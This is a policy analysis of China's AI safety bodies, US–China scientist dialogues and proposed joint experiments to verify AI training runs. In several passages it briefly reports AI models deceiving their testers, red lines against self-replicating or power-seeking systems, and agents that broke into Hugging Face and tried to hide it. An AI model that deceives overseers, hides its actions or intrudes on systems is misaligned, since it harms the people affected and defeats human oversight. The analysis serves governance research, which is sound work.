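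CnAISDA is a coalition, so the government did not have to choose among competing groups. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* lists its members, which include Tsinghua, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and two research bodies linked to the industry ministry. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful planning agency, has confirmed that CnAISDA has state backing, but its legal position remains unclear. In 2025 it had no visible staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English.

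Its main job is to represent China in discussions with foreign experts, and it can also advise the government. It has no known power over companies and does not test models itself, though several of its members do. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published an assessment of Chinese and foreign models in July 2025. The assessment covered risks such as deception and help with biological weapons, and the laboratory ran its tests with software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Using the same software is a modest example of the shared methods that seismologists needed, and it did not require a treaty.

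Another member, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), invites companies to register for its safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities have also begun to build a state-led benchmark for problems such as data leaks and false answers. Concordia AI runs independent tests, and its *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while protection against loss of control had stagnated.

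None of this amounts to compulsory testing for catastrophic risks, but China already has some of the laws it would need. Since 2023 it has required providers of public chatbots to carry out security assessments, which focus on politically sensitive content. Unlike Britain's institute, the Chinese government could probably require companies to test for loss of control as well, if its leaders wanted to.

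### From scientists' papers to official texts

Chinese leaders do not say where their ideas about AI come from, so outsiders compare the wording and dates of statements by scientists and officials. This method can show that scientists used a phrase first, but it can rarely show that officials took the phrase from them.

| Idea | Scientists' version | Official version | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
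| AI must stay under human control | Committee chaired by Xue, 2021 | Ministry's ethical norms, 2021; Xi's speech, July 2026 | Shown for the norms, inferred for the speech |
| A Chinese AI safety institute | Yao and Zhang, July 2024 | CnAISDA, February 2025 | Fairly strong: some of the people who asked for it now lead it |
| Early warning of AI risks | CnAISDA's launch document, February 2025 | Xi's remarks to the Politburo, April 2025 | Inferred from wording and timing |
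| A "public good" | Report led by Xue, 2024 | Xi's remarks to the Politburo, April 2025 | Inferred, and the meaning changed |
| AI could escape control | Statements by Chinese and Western scientists from 2023 | Xi's speech, July 2026 | Inferred |

Xi's call for early warning of AI risks may not reflect the influence of AI scientists. CnAISDA's founding document called for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. Two months later, Xi called the risks of AI unprecedented and asked for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. ChinaTalk concludes that the thinking of experts such as Yao and Xue is resonating at the top of the party. But China's 2007 law on emergencies already used the language of monitoring and early warning for floods and epidemics, so an official could have borrowed the phrase from there without reading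 anything by an AI scientist.

The public-good case is weaker still. Xue's report described AI safety as a global public good, because reducing the risk protects everyone. Xi described AI itself as an "international public good", in a passage about spreading the technology to developing countries. Chinese officials had long used the same expression for the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. If Xi's speechwriters did take the phrase from Xue, they did not use it to make his argument about safety.

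At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). He had raised loss of control at a Politburo session in January, but in a discussion of future technologies in general. Rebecca Arcesati, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* on the Shanghai speech, thinks it was his first known mention of loss of control as a risk of AI in particular. Chinese scientists had been warning about this risk for years, but Xi spoke after models had become far more capable. Xiaomeng Lu suggests in the same forum that Beijing took the risk more seriously once Chinese models approached the frontier. The scientists may have given leaders the terms to discuss a problem that advances in AI would have forced them to confront anyway.

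### Advisers or envoys?

Sceptics think the Chinese state uses these scientists mainly to make a good impression abroad. CnAISDA, which launched in Paris and has an English-only website, fits this view well. Singer and colleagues believe its leaders' concern is genuine, but think the government supports it mainly in order to take part in global discussions. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports a harsher suspicion, that Beijing will use safety talks as cover for complaints about American export controls.

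Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, finds that experts on frontier risks have far less authority inside the government than the security agencies or the economic ministries. The security agencies care most about controlling information, and the economic ministries want companies to adopt AI quickly. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk, beginning with political security and the danger that fake videos of leaders might cause unrest. When Dario Amodei proposed slowing AI development that month, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as fearmongering.

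According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, many academic debates have little effect on policy. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon.

On the other hand, a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* argues that groups within China have raised these issues and won some attention from leaders, who are still undecided. Haas expects experts to matter most when leaders are undecided in this way. The safety framework has also changed, and its September 2026 version recognises the risks of losing control of AI and of AI helping to make biological weapons. Chinese developers and local officials read these documents, so they cannot be meant only for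 foreign readers.

A better test would be whether Chinese leaders give something up at home because of a risk that the scientists identified. They haven't clearly done so yet. China introduced new export controls on AI in the autumn of 2026, but Arcesati had already found it unclear whether such limits reflected worry about unsafe models or about losing valuable technology. Kendra Schaefer, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. If such rules covered loss of control and delayed a profitable Chinese model, the sceptical reading would be much harder to defend.

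The two readings are also compatible. Khrushchev's government distributed Sakharov's article on fallout because it suited Soviet diplomacy, but the estimate in it was Sakharov's own. A state that promotes its scientists for show gives them a platform, and its leaders may later find it awkward to ignore what they say.

### Compared with the Soviet case

On present evidence, Chinese AI scientists are less close to their leaders than Kurchatov or Velikhov was. No public source describes Yao or Zeng arguing with Xi about AI in private, but outsiders learned about Sakharov's note to Khrushchev only years later, so the lack of reports is weak evidence. An analyst in 1961 who relied on Soviet newspapers would have concluded that physicists had no opinion on nuclear testing. One difference was visible at the time, however. The Soviet Union sent leading scientists to Geneva in 1958, with a diplomat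 beside them, while foreign ministry officials led the Chinese delegation to the first official AI talks with the United States, in Geneva in 2024.

Secrecy gave Soviet physicists influence because leaders could not get their knowledge anywhere else. Chinese safety researchers mostly publish their work. Concordia AI counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety from China in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Foreign colleagues can check those papers, which they could not do with Kurchatov's calculations. But a Chinese minister who dislikes a professor's warning can ask for a more optimistic assessment from a company, which may know its own models better than the professor does.

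Chinese scientists have had much more freedom to travel. The Soviet government did not let Sakharov go abroad until 1988. Yao taught at Princeton before moving to Tsinghua in 2004, and Zhang worked at Microsoft for many years, so both know American colleagues far better than most Soviet academicians could. This freedom may be shrinking, at least for people with commercially valuable knowledge. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Washington has also made contact harder by putting the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. An American university's lawyers might forbid conversations with the academy's researchers, even though the listing does not.

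Soviet academicians worked for the state and owned no company shares. In China, academic and commercial careers overlap much more. Zhang used to run Baidu, Yao's undergraduate programme has trained many founders of AI start-ups, and Tang Jie is both a Tsinghua professor and a co-founder of Z.ai. Scientists like these can tell officials what a frontier company is doing. But a Chinese company can lose its business quickly if its chatbot produces something politically unacceptable, so a scientist who depends on such a company has another reason to be careful about contradicting the government.

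## What have US–China scientist dialogues achieved?

Chinese and Western AI scientists have signed five joint statements since 2023 at meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They have agreed on several dangers, on what researchers should study, and on some wording that later appeared in a document from a state-backed Chinese body. Nobody has yet shown that the US or Chinese government changed a decision because of these dialogues. The two governments resumed official talks on AI in September 2026 as part of a trade negotiation.

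### The five IDAIS statements

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, started the series in October 2023, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises the meetings. Each meeting has brought senior scientists and governance experts together for a few days to draft a statement.

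| Meeting | Main concern | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of frontier AI | Registration of the most capable models; a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic and existential risks | Red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Loss of control and malicious use | An international body, evidence of safety from developers, funds for verification research |
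| Shanghai, July 2025 | Models that deceive their developers | Safety checks before release; red lines that countries can verify |
| London, April 2026 | Cyber and biological attacks by non-state groups | Testing, delayed release and controls on access |

According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the Beijing signatories wanted to prohibit systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. But researchers had no agreed test for whether a model had crossed one of these lines.

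At Venice they tried to fill this gap with recommendations, which Gardels reprints in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Developers would test models against "early-warning thresholds", levels of ability which suggest that a model is close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. If a model exceeded them, its developer would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system is unlikely to cause harm, and governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before training continued. The signatories also wanted research into ways for countries to check each other's claims, including declarations of large training runs.

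By the time of the Shanghai meeting, researchers had seen models deceive their testers in experiments. The signatories focused on keeping such systems under human control and asked developers to demonstrate safety before release.

The London statement, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints in full, is the most specific of the five. The signatories predicted that within a year, by April 2027, non-state actors with "minimal capacity" would have some cyberattack abilities that only states used to have. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to put this in a legal compact rather than rely on promises. Defenders would get early access to a new model so they could repair the flaws it found. To limit biological misuse, developers would filter dangerous material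 out of training data, and companies that make synthetic DNA would have to screen their orders.

This change of subject made agreement easier. Both governments fear that terrorists will use AI, whereas the Beijing red lines would mostly restrict the two countries' own companies. The London signatories asked each leading country to build its own capacity to test models, but did not ask the two countries to let each other check the results. Their statement mentions loss of control only as one of the risks that might follow. The change also came soon after AI models found serious flaws in widely used software.

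Gardels compares IDAIS with Pugwash and stresses the importance of scientists who are "disinterested" but know the technology from the inside. Only some of the signatories fit that description. The best known are university professors, although Zhang Ya-Qin used to run Baidu. In Beijing, Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, and Li Hang of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, also signed the red lines. Nobody signed from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models.

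### The Singapore Consensus

Employees of American frontier companies did contribute to the Singapore Consensus. In April 2025 Singapore hosted a meeting of researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere, who agreed on priorities for AI safety research in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. A second meeting in May 2026 led to a new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026), with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The new edition added a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse, because incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

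The contributors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Two work for CAICT, the Chinese state-linked academy that runs safety assessments. The British, Japanese and South Korean AI institutes each sent someone, but nobody on the list is from a US government agency. All the contributors gave their own views, so their employers have not promised anything.

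The contributors' priorities include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, safeguards that survive further training of open models, and ways to check the AI systems that companies now use to oversee other AI systems. If researchers developed these, American and Chinese testers would share more methods, as seismologists did.

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark of Anthropic found the results similar to his company's. This is only one executive's remark, but it is an encouraging sign that rival laboratories could at least compare findings.

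Casper and colleagues call the consensus "not a policy document", which probably explains why employees of rival companies could support it. A company can favour research into deceptive models without delaying its next release. The contributors also admit that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Developers had too little incentive to use those methods, and a list of research priorities cannot give them more.

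### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Diplomats call unofficial talks between experts from different countries Track II dialogues. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University have run one on AI and national security. Edelman and Hass discuss it from the American side in *From Geneva* (2026). Both have taken part on that side and have worked in government.

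Edelman thinks the main advantage of such talks is that participants can explore where policies might overlap while their governments keep "total deniability". Officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study, so they may welcome ideas that someone else has worked through. Hass adds that progress is very uneven, and that some meetings seem to achieve nothing before a later one is suddenly productive.

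These are sensible claims about how Track II talks can help, but neither man identifies a government decision that came from this dialogue. Edelman, Hass and their Chinese counterpart, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, specialize in foreign and technology policy. They can judge what a government might accept, but would need AI researchers to tell them whether a proposed test works.

In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers are getting fewer opportunities to meet directly. Some may fear that joining a technical discussion will cause trouble for their employers or make future travel difficult. She suggests meeting online or in third countries, and setting up a joint technical working group that would meet regularly.

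### What the governments have done

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. According to Singer, the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames poor preparation, because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda. At the 1958 Geneva talks, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union both sent scientists to discuss the same question.

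In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for nearly two years, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said it could begin within four to eight weeks, but it began after about four months.

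The first session took place during trade talks in New York and Washington on 20–23 September. China's commerce ministry announced that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng would lead the dialogue, the next session would take place by the end of November, and the two sides would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The announcement does not mention scientists. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry kept writing "artificial intelligence".

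As of mid-November, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that private companies had no part in the plan. This could be a serious weakness, because a company would usually notice its model misbehaving well before the Treasury did.

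*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an October article by the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, described what the November session might cover. The account had spoken to people close to the negotiations and to Track II participants. The two sides might discuss how to classify AI risks, including what counts as a "major risk" or a serious loss of control. They might also decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what information to share. Bessent expected the countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

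It is unclear whether the November session took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention a military agreement. Neither account mentions a session of the AI dialogue, and five days later Gilad Abiri's article in Caixin, a Chinese business publication, still described the session as due that month.

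Trump told NBC that the two leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). An epistemic community could help turn that phrase into a rule that officials can apply, but no public account shows that either leader asked scientists to do so.

### What former negotiators expect

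Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who did the research at the AI policy organisation GovAI, polled 13 people in 2026 about what an official dialogue could achieve. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and the other six worked on AI safety or in Track II dialogues. Kimmel asked them to rate 12 possible topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance of real progress, and for value in reducing serious risks.

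Both groups thought the topics were valuable. But the former officials gave only two a better than 50% chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the leading topics included chemical, biological and nuclear threats, biosecurity controls on models, and risks from non-state actors.

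The samples are tiny, and Kimmel chose the participants through professional contacts and referrals. If one of the seven officials had rated a topic 4 instead of 2, its average would have risen by almost 0.3, so the exact order of the topics means little. The gap between the groups is more believable because it appeared on almost every question, though it might still reflect whom Kimmel knew.

The officials have reasons to be pessimistic. China suspended several dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to use a crisis telephone line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. A 2015 agreement against hacking to steal trade secrets soon failed, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge a hacker's intent.

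Even if the AI specialists are right that these topics are technically manageable, the former officials may be right that the talks will fail for other reasons. Xiao similarly writes that the main obstacles are "less technical than political".

### Did governments take up the scientists' ideas?

The best evidence that the dialogues had influence is the phrase "early-warning thresholds". Yao and the other Venice signatories used it five months before it appeared in the founding document of the China AI Safety and Development Association, the kind of body Yao had called for. Coincidence seems unlikely because the wording is so similar and some of the same people were involved in both. The idea reached a state-backed body, but it did not become a rule for companies.

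It is much harder to credit scientists with the 2024 nuclear agreement. Experts had discussed military AI in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue for years, but the United States had already announced in 2022 that it would keep humans involved in its nuclear decisions. Even the role of the official talks is disputed. Concordia AI credits the Geneva meeting with producing the agreement, while Singer says the meeting brought no meaningful progress. In any case, the two presidents were stating a principle, which did not require a technical method.

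The London statement may have influenced the official dialogue, but the scientists and Treasury Secretary Bessent were probably reacting to the same new models. The statement warned about non-state groups with powerful AI in April 2026, and in May Bessent said the dialogue would try to keep powerful models away from such groups. However, he had already warned that criminals could use AI to attack American banks.

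Scientists and policy experts had also proposed something like the incident channel before the governments agreed to it. The Venice signatories wanted experts and safety authorities to set up incident reporting, and shortly before the May summit Xiao called for ways to communicate about AI incidents. But Bessent described the channel as an American proposal. Officials have known about crisis hotlines since the Cold War and could have thought of one for AI on their own, particularly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

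A direct citation is stronger evidence of influence than similar wording. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established foreign policy think tank, cited the *International AI Safety Report* to argue that managing AI risks had become a global problem. Xiao used the report's risk categories to suggest an agenda for the official talks. Bengio and his co-authors did not write the report for a US–China dialogue, but it seems to have given Chinese policy experts a convenient common vocabulary. Officials may read these experts' work, but a citation in an essay does not show that they have.

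At least one piece of advice was clearly not followed. In September Xiao urged both governments not to announce new technology restrictions just before a dialogue. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

Scientists have sometimes had direct access to officials. In 2024, IDAIS participants presented the Beijing red lines to senior Chinese officials the day after agreeing on them. According to the organisers, the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but the organisers had an interest in reporting a success, and officials are often polite to distinguished visitors. If the meeting influenced Chinese policy, outsiders might not learn of it for years.

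### Do the statements make any difference?

Dong Ting, who works at the same Tsinghua centre as Xiao, finds these meetings frustrating. *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025) describes repeated conferences at which leading experts identify shared risks and sign declarations, only for competition to resume as soon as the panels end. Dong attributes this to countries also competing to define the risk. Defining frontier models as the greatest danger, for instance, makes American companies essential partners in controlling it. China prefers to call AI safety a "global public good", which supports its argument that a few countries should not make all the rules.

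This seems partly right, but national interest can't explain every choice of words. Bengio and Russell also signed the Venice statement, which described AI safety as a global public good. They may have had different reasons from their Chinese colleagues, but each side could accept the other's language.

The complaint that the dialogues have not changed developers' conduct is harder to answer. The Beijing signatories wanted to prohibit systems that deceive their creators or enable cyberattacks. Two years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and tried to hide it. Developers had not agreed to these red lines, and neither government had required them to.

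Some American sceptics argue that talks can do harm. Kimmel reports their view that China gives up very little in direct negotiations and benefits when long discussions delay change. Kimmel adds that both governments may want a dialogue mainly for appearances, perhaps to look responsible or to have something positive to announce after a difficult summit. Scientists who take part could then help leaders avoid a decision.

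The usual reply is that these channels produce results only when leaders want them. Velikhov could help bring American seismologists to Kazakhstan quickly because he already knew American physicists before Gorbachev came to power. Building those relationships afterwards would have taken much longer. Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua researcher, says of the incident channel in Lim and Kok's article that the two countries need to recognise shared vulnerabilities but don't have to trust each other first.

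The Soviet example supports this reply, but defenders of any fruitless dialogue can always say that leaders were not ready. A fairer test is whether the scientists have prepared something useful for when leaders are ready. The Western and Soviet experts of 1958 could give diplomats a design for a monitoring network and an optimistic estimate of what it would miss.

Chinese and American officials now plan to discuss what counts as a serious loss of control. The IDAIS scientists can offer them red lines and the idea of early-warning thresholds, but have not agreed on which test results would show that a model had crossed either. Laboratories would probably give negotiators different answers about how well a model must be able to improve itself before governments should intervene.

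## What would give AI experts comparable authority and access?

Most proposals for strengthening AI experts' position would give them something nuclear scientists had, such as regular access to officials or experiments shared with the other side. The table compares five of these proposals with the conditions for influence drawn from the Cold War.

| Proposal | Conditions it would help to meet | Main cost |
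|---|---|---|
| Standing panel of cleared scientists | Needed knowledge, a seat in government | Scarce people, who would have to give up company pay |
| Joint technical conference | Shared methods, a counterpart abroad, a measurable question | A few months of experts' time |
| Joint verification experiment | Shared methods, a counterpart abroad, a measurable question | A few million dollars and some disclosure |
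| Long-term public funding | Needed knowledge, shared methods | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Consensus work at AI conferences | Shared methods, a counterpart abroad | Volunteers' time |

None of them would create political demand. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that verification cannot give the two governments a shared interest in restraint if they don't already have one.

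### A cleared panel without company ties

The obvious model is JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who have advised the US government on defence since 1960. Members hold security clearances but keep their university jobs. In August 1995 a JASON study led by the physicist Sidney Drell found that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without nuclear tests. President Clinton announced the same month that he would seek a complete test ban, although some officials had wanted to keep very small tests.

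Daley suggests a cleared or jointly trusted panel for AI, which would test claims that a cheater could evade monitoring. It would keep its methods secret but publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are. A proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists would give assessment work to federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Cleared federal staff would make the final decisions.

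Another plan, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, focuses on access. It recommends a stronger version of the American testing centre, whose director would by law be the president's principal adviser on AI risks. The director could put warnings into the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior security officials.

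Current American policy relies on the companies instead. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Companies hold the most important secrets about AI, so besides security clearances, an expert panel would need a legal right to examine unreleased models and training records. Professors might not know what to ask for, while recent company staff would know but might still own shares. A reasonable compromise would be an academic majority, plus a few people who had just left companies, sold their shares and agreed to serve for a year or two. Those people would be hard to recruit at government pay.

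### A conference with one question

A joint conference would bring American and Chinese experts together to answer a single technical question, as the Geneva experts tried to do in 1958. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends bringing more scientists into unofficial dialogues to identify technical problems and solutions.

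Daley describes an agreement that would be a suitable subject for such a conference. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a certain size on the chips the agreement covered, and let the other monitor it. The experts would work out how inspectors could confirm a declared run and how likely they would be to notice an undeclared one.

AI experts should not decide how much risk of cheating is acceptable. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, and Daley notes that neither number came from a seismologist. Suppose intelligence agencies find 20 suspicious data centres in a year, one of them is hosting a banned training run, and an inspection always detects such a run. Inspectors choosing sites at random would have a 15% chance of finding it with three visits and a 35% chance with seven. Scientists can calculate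 these figures, but only a government can say whether a 15% risk of getting caught is enough to deter its rival.

The findings of a one-off conference would soon be out of date. Under the START treaties on nuclear arms, a permanent commission of diplomats, military officials and technical experts from both countries met several times a year to settle disputes, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). A similar commission for AI could revise the first conference's findings as new evidence came in. The Geneva experts had no agreed procedure for revising their findings, so the Hardtack II data caused a crisis.

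Experts might analyse the data to suit their governments, as each delegation did in 1959. The organisers could reduce this risk by making both sides commit to their statistical methods before seeing any results. But a government that disliked the results could still tell its experts to reject them.

### The joint experiment in detail

An experiment would give such a conference something to analyse, and several groups have suggested parts of one. Harack and colleagues describe a data centre, verified by both sides, that could run computations without exposing private data. A Chinese specialist quoted in AI Safety in China favours "joint or parallel scenario exercises" on AI risks. A first experiment might combine these ideas with existing prototypes.

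Each country would send about fifteen people, mainly hardware engineers, AI researchers and statisticians, with one or two officials to observe. The American team could come from universities and from Sandia. The laboratory's paper recommends its Cooperative Monitoring Center for this kind of contact. The Chinese team could come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, which already test models. Singapore, which has hosted researchers from both countries, would be a natural location. Companies could lend engineers but would not judge the results.

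The teams would use two clusters of 64 chips, one of Nvidia chips and one of Huawei's Ascend chips. They would run only fully open models such as OLMo, so that the building contained no frontier model to steal. They would test whether inspectors could detect training on a cluster that was supposed to be doing only inference. That a cluster is doing only inference is one of the claims Amodo wants to make checkable.

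1. Before anyone travels, each side publishes power recordings of known work on its own country's chips. This would do the job of the explosion data that the two governments exchanged in 1988.
2. Each side attaches its own meters to both clusters and gets its own copy of the hashed traffic records.
3. The American team runs the Nvidia cluster and the Chinese team runs the Ascend cluster, for 400 sessions of six hours each. A sealed random draw tells them to hide training in 100 sessions and to do only the declared work in the other 300.
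4. Analysts from both countries, who have no contact with the operators, label every session. They submit their answers before anyone opens the draw.

If the analysts caught all 100 hidden runs on a cluster, they could be 95% confident of a detection rate above about 97%. If they raised no false alarms in the 300 honest sessions, they could be equally confident that the false-alarm rate was below about 1%. The two countries' analysts should also agree with each other on nearly every session, as the American and Soviet scientists did about the yields in 1988.

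These results would justify a larger trial, but not a treaty. A false-alarm rate of 1% per session would produce about 1,460 false alarms a year at 100 data centres. The disguises that work on 64 chips may also differ from those that work on 100,000.

The teams would also have to measure what the monitoring reveals beyond compliance. Daley uses "filterability" to mean that inspectors can learn whether the other side complied without learning much else. To test this, operators could secretly run one of eight models in each of 80 extra sessions and ask the rival analysts to guess which. Random guessing would give about ten correct answers. If the analysts got 30, the compliance data would clearly be leaking information. Daley warns that a rival may use future AI tools to extract more from stored data, so the teams could repeat the test on the same recordings a year later.

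China would reveal how its chips use power, which might let American analysts estimate the chips' efficiency and reliability. The United States would reveal less about its chips, since Nvidia's are already common abroad, but more about how well its analysts can detect training. Both sides would learn which disguises work. Scher acknowledges that verification research can guide evaders, so the teams might publish detection rates but withhold the details of successful disguises.

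The 480 sessions would take four months, and running both clusters for that long would cost about $740,000 at $2 per chip per hour. Staff and custom instruments would probably bring the total to several million dollars, well below the cost of the 1988 experiment.

Legal restrictions might be a bigger obstacle than engineering problems. American export rules can treat a conversation as an export if it reveals controlled technology to a foreigner, even inside the United States. According to War on the Rocks, the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models required a licence for any "foreign person", including the company's own foreign employees. Using open models and published methods would avoid many of these restrictions, but the American team would still need written permission to discuss how the chips and meters work, and the Chinese team would need clearance under China's export controls.

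Participants would also worry about their careers. Sternstein (2026), in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*, describes plans to use AI to screen academics who receive defence money. Experts warned that the software misidentifies the kind of partnership involved. A professor might reasonably refuse to join without a letter saying that the government had approved the project.

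A meter could also contain a hidden transmitter. To guard against this, the visiting team could bring ten copies of each device, and the hosts would take nine apart and install the tenth. If the team bugged one copy, it would have a one-in-ten chance of getting that copy installed. If the team bugged two or more, the hosts would find at least one, provided their engineers could recognise a bug.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that the official dialogue be a modest exchange of technical practices on problems such as cyberattacks, without bargaining or arms control. MacCarthy and Schonander would probably think all this premature. The experiment is consistent with part of their advice, because neither side would have to limit its AI development and neither would make its participation conditional on a concession. But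 practising how to monitor a rival's training is a step towards arms control, and either government might refuse for that reason.

Daley raises the more fundamental problem that better instruments can make a deal harder to reach, because an instrument that detects more cheating may also reveal more secrets. The inspected country then restricts access, the inspecting country becomes less certain and demands more, and opponents at home use the uncertainty to argue against any agreement. The leakage test would at least replace some of this fear with a measurement, and high leakage would be a good reason not to install the instrument.

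### Paying for a discipline

Small trials need people who can spend years on them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a dedicated US government project for verification. The project would include a defence contract for Nvidia to speed up work on monitoring hardware, and it might link up with similar efforts abroad. Sam Altman has talked with the White House about building tools to pace AI development, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

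A discipline is beginning to form. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May, alongside a major computer security conference, to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without full access to them. But a workshop cannot provide careers for doctoral students. Congress's funding for the Vela programme in 1960 and 1961 would be worth more than $500 million today, over thirty times the American testing centre's 2026 budget.

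Long-term funding would train experts who did not need a job at an AI company. When governments lost interest in a test ban, seismologists could still study earthquakes. AI verification researchers would also need another use for their skills, and they might find one in cloud computing, where customers want proof of which model handled their data.

Agencies that enforce export controls are another possible customer for verification methods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that checks on where chips are and who uses them would be a chance to test methods for later AI agreements. This makes sense technically but could be a diplomatic mistake, because Chinese officials would have good reason to distrust a device that American engineers had developed to enforce restrictions on China. Public money for verification should therefore not come only from export-control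 agencies. It would also help if China and third countries paid for their own research, so that no single government owned the methods.

### Conferences and learned societies

AI researchers already gather in large numbers without a treaty. NeurIPS, the best-known AI conference, had over 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that existing bodies collect evidence but none has a proper process for reaching consensus, and that NeurIPS has the reputation and membership to lead one. The paper predates the UN's scientific panel.

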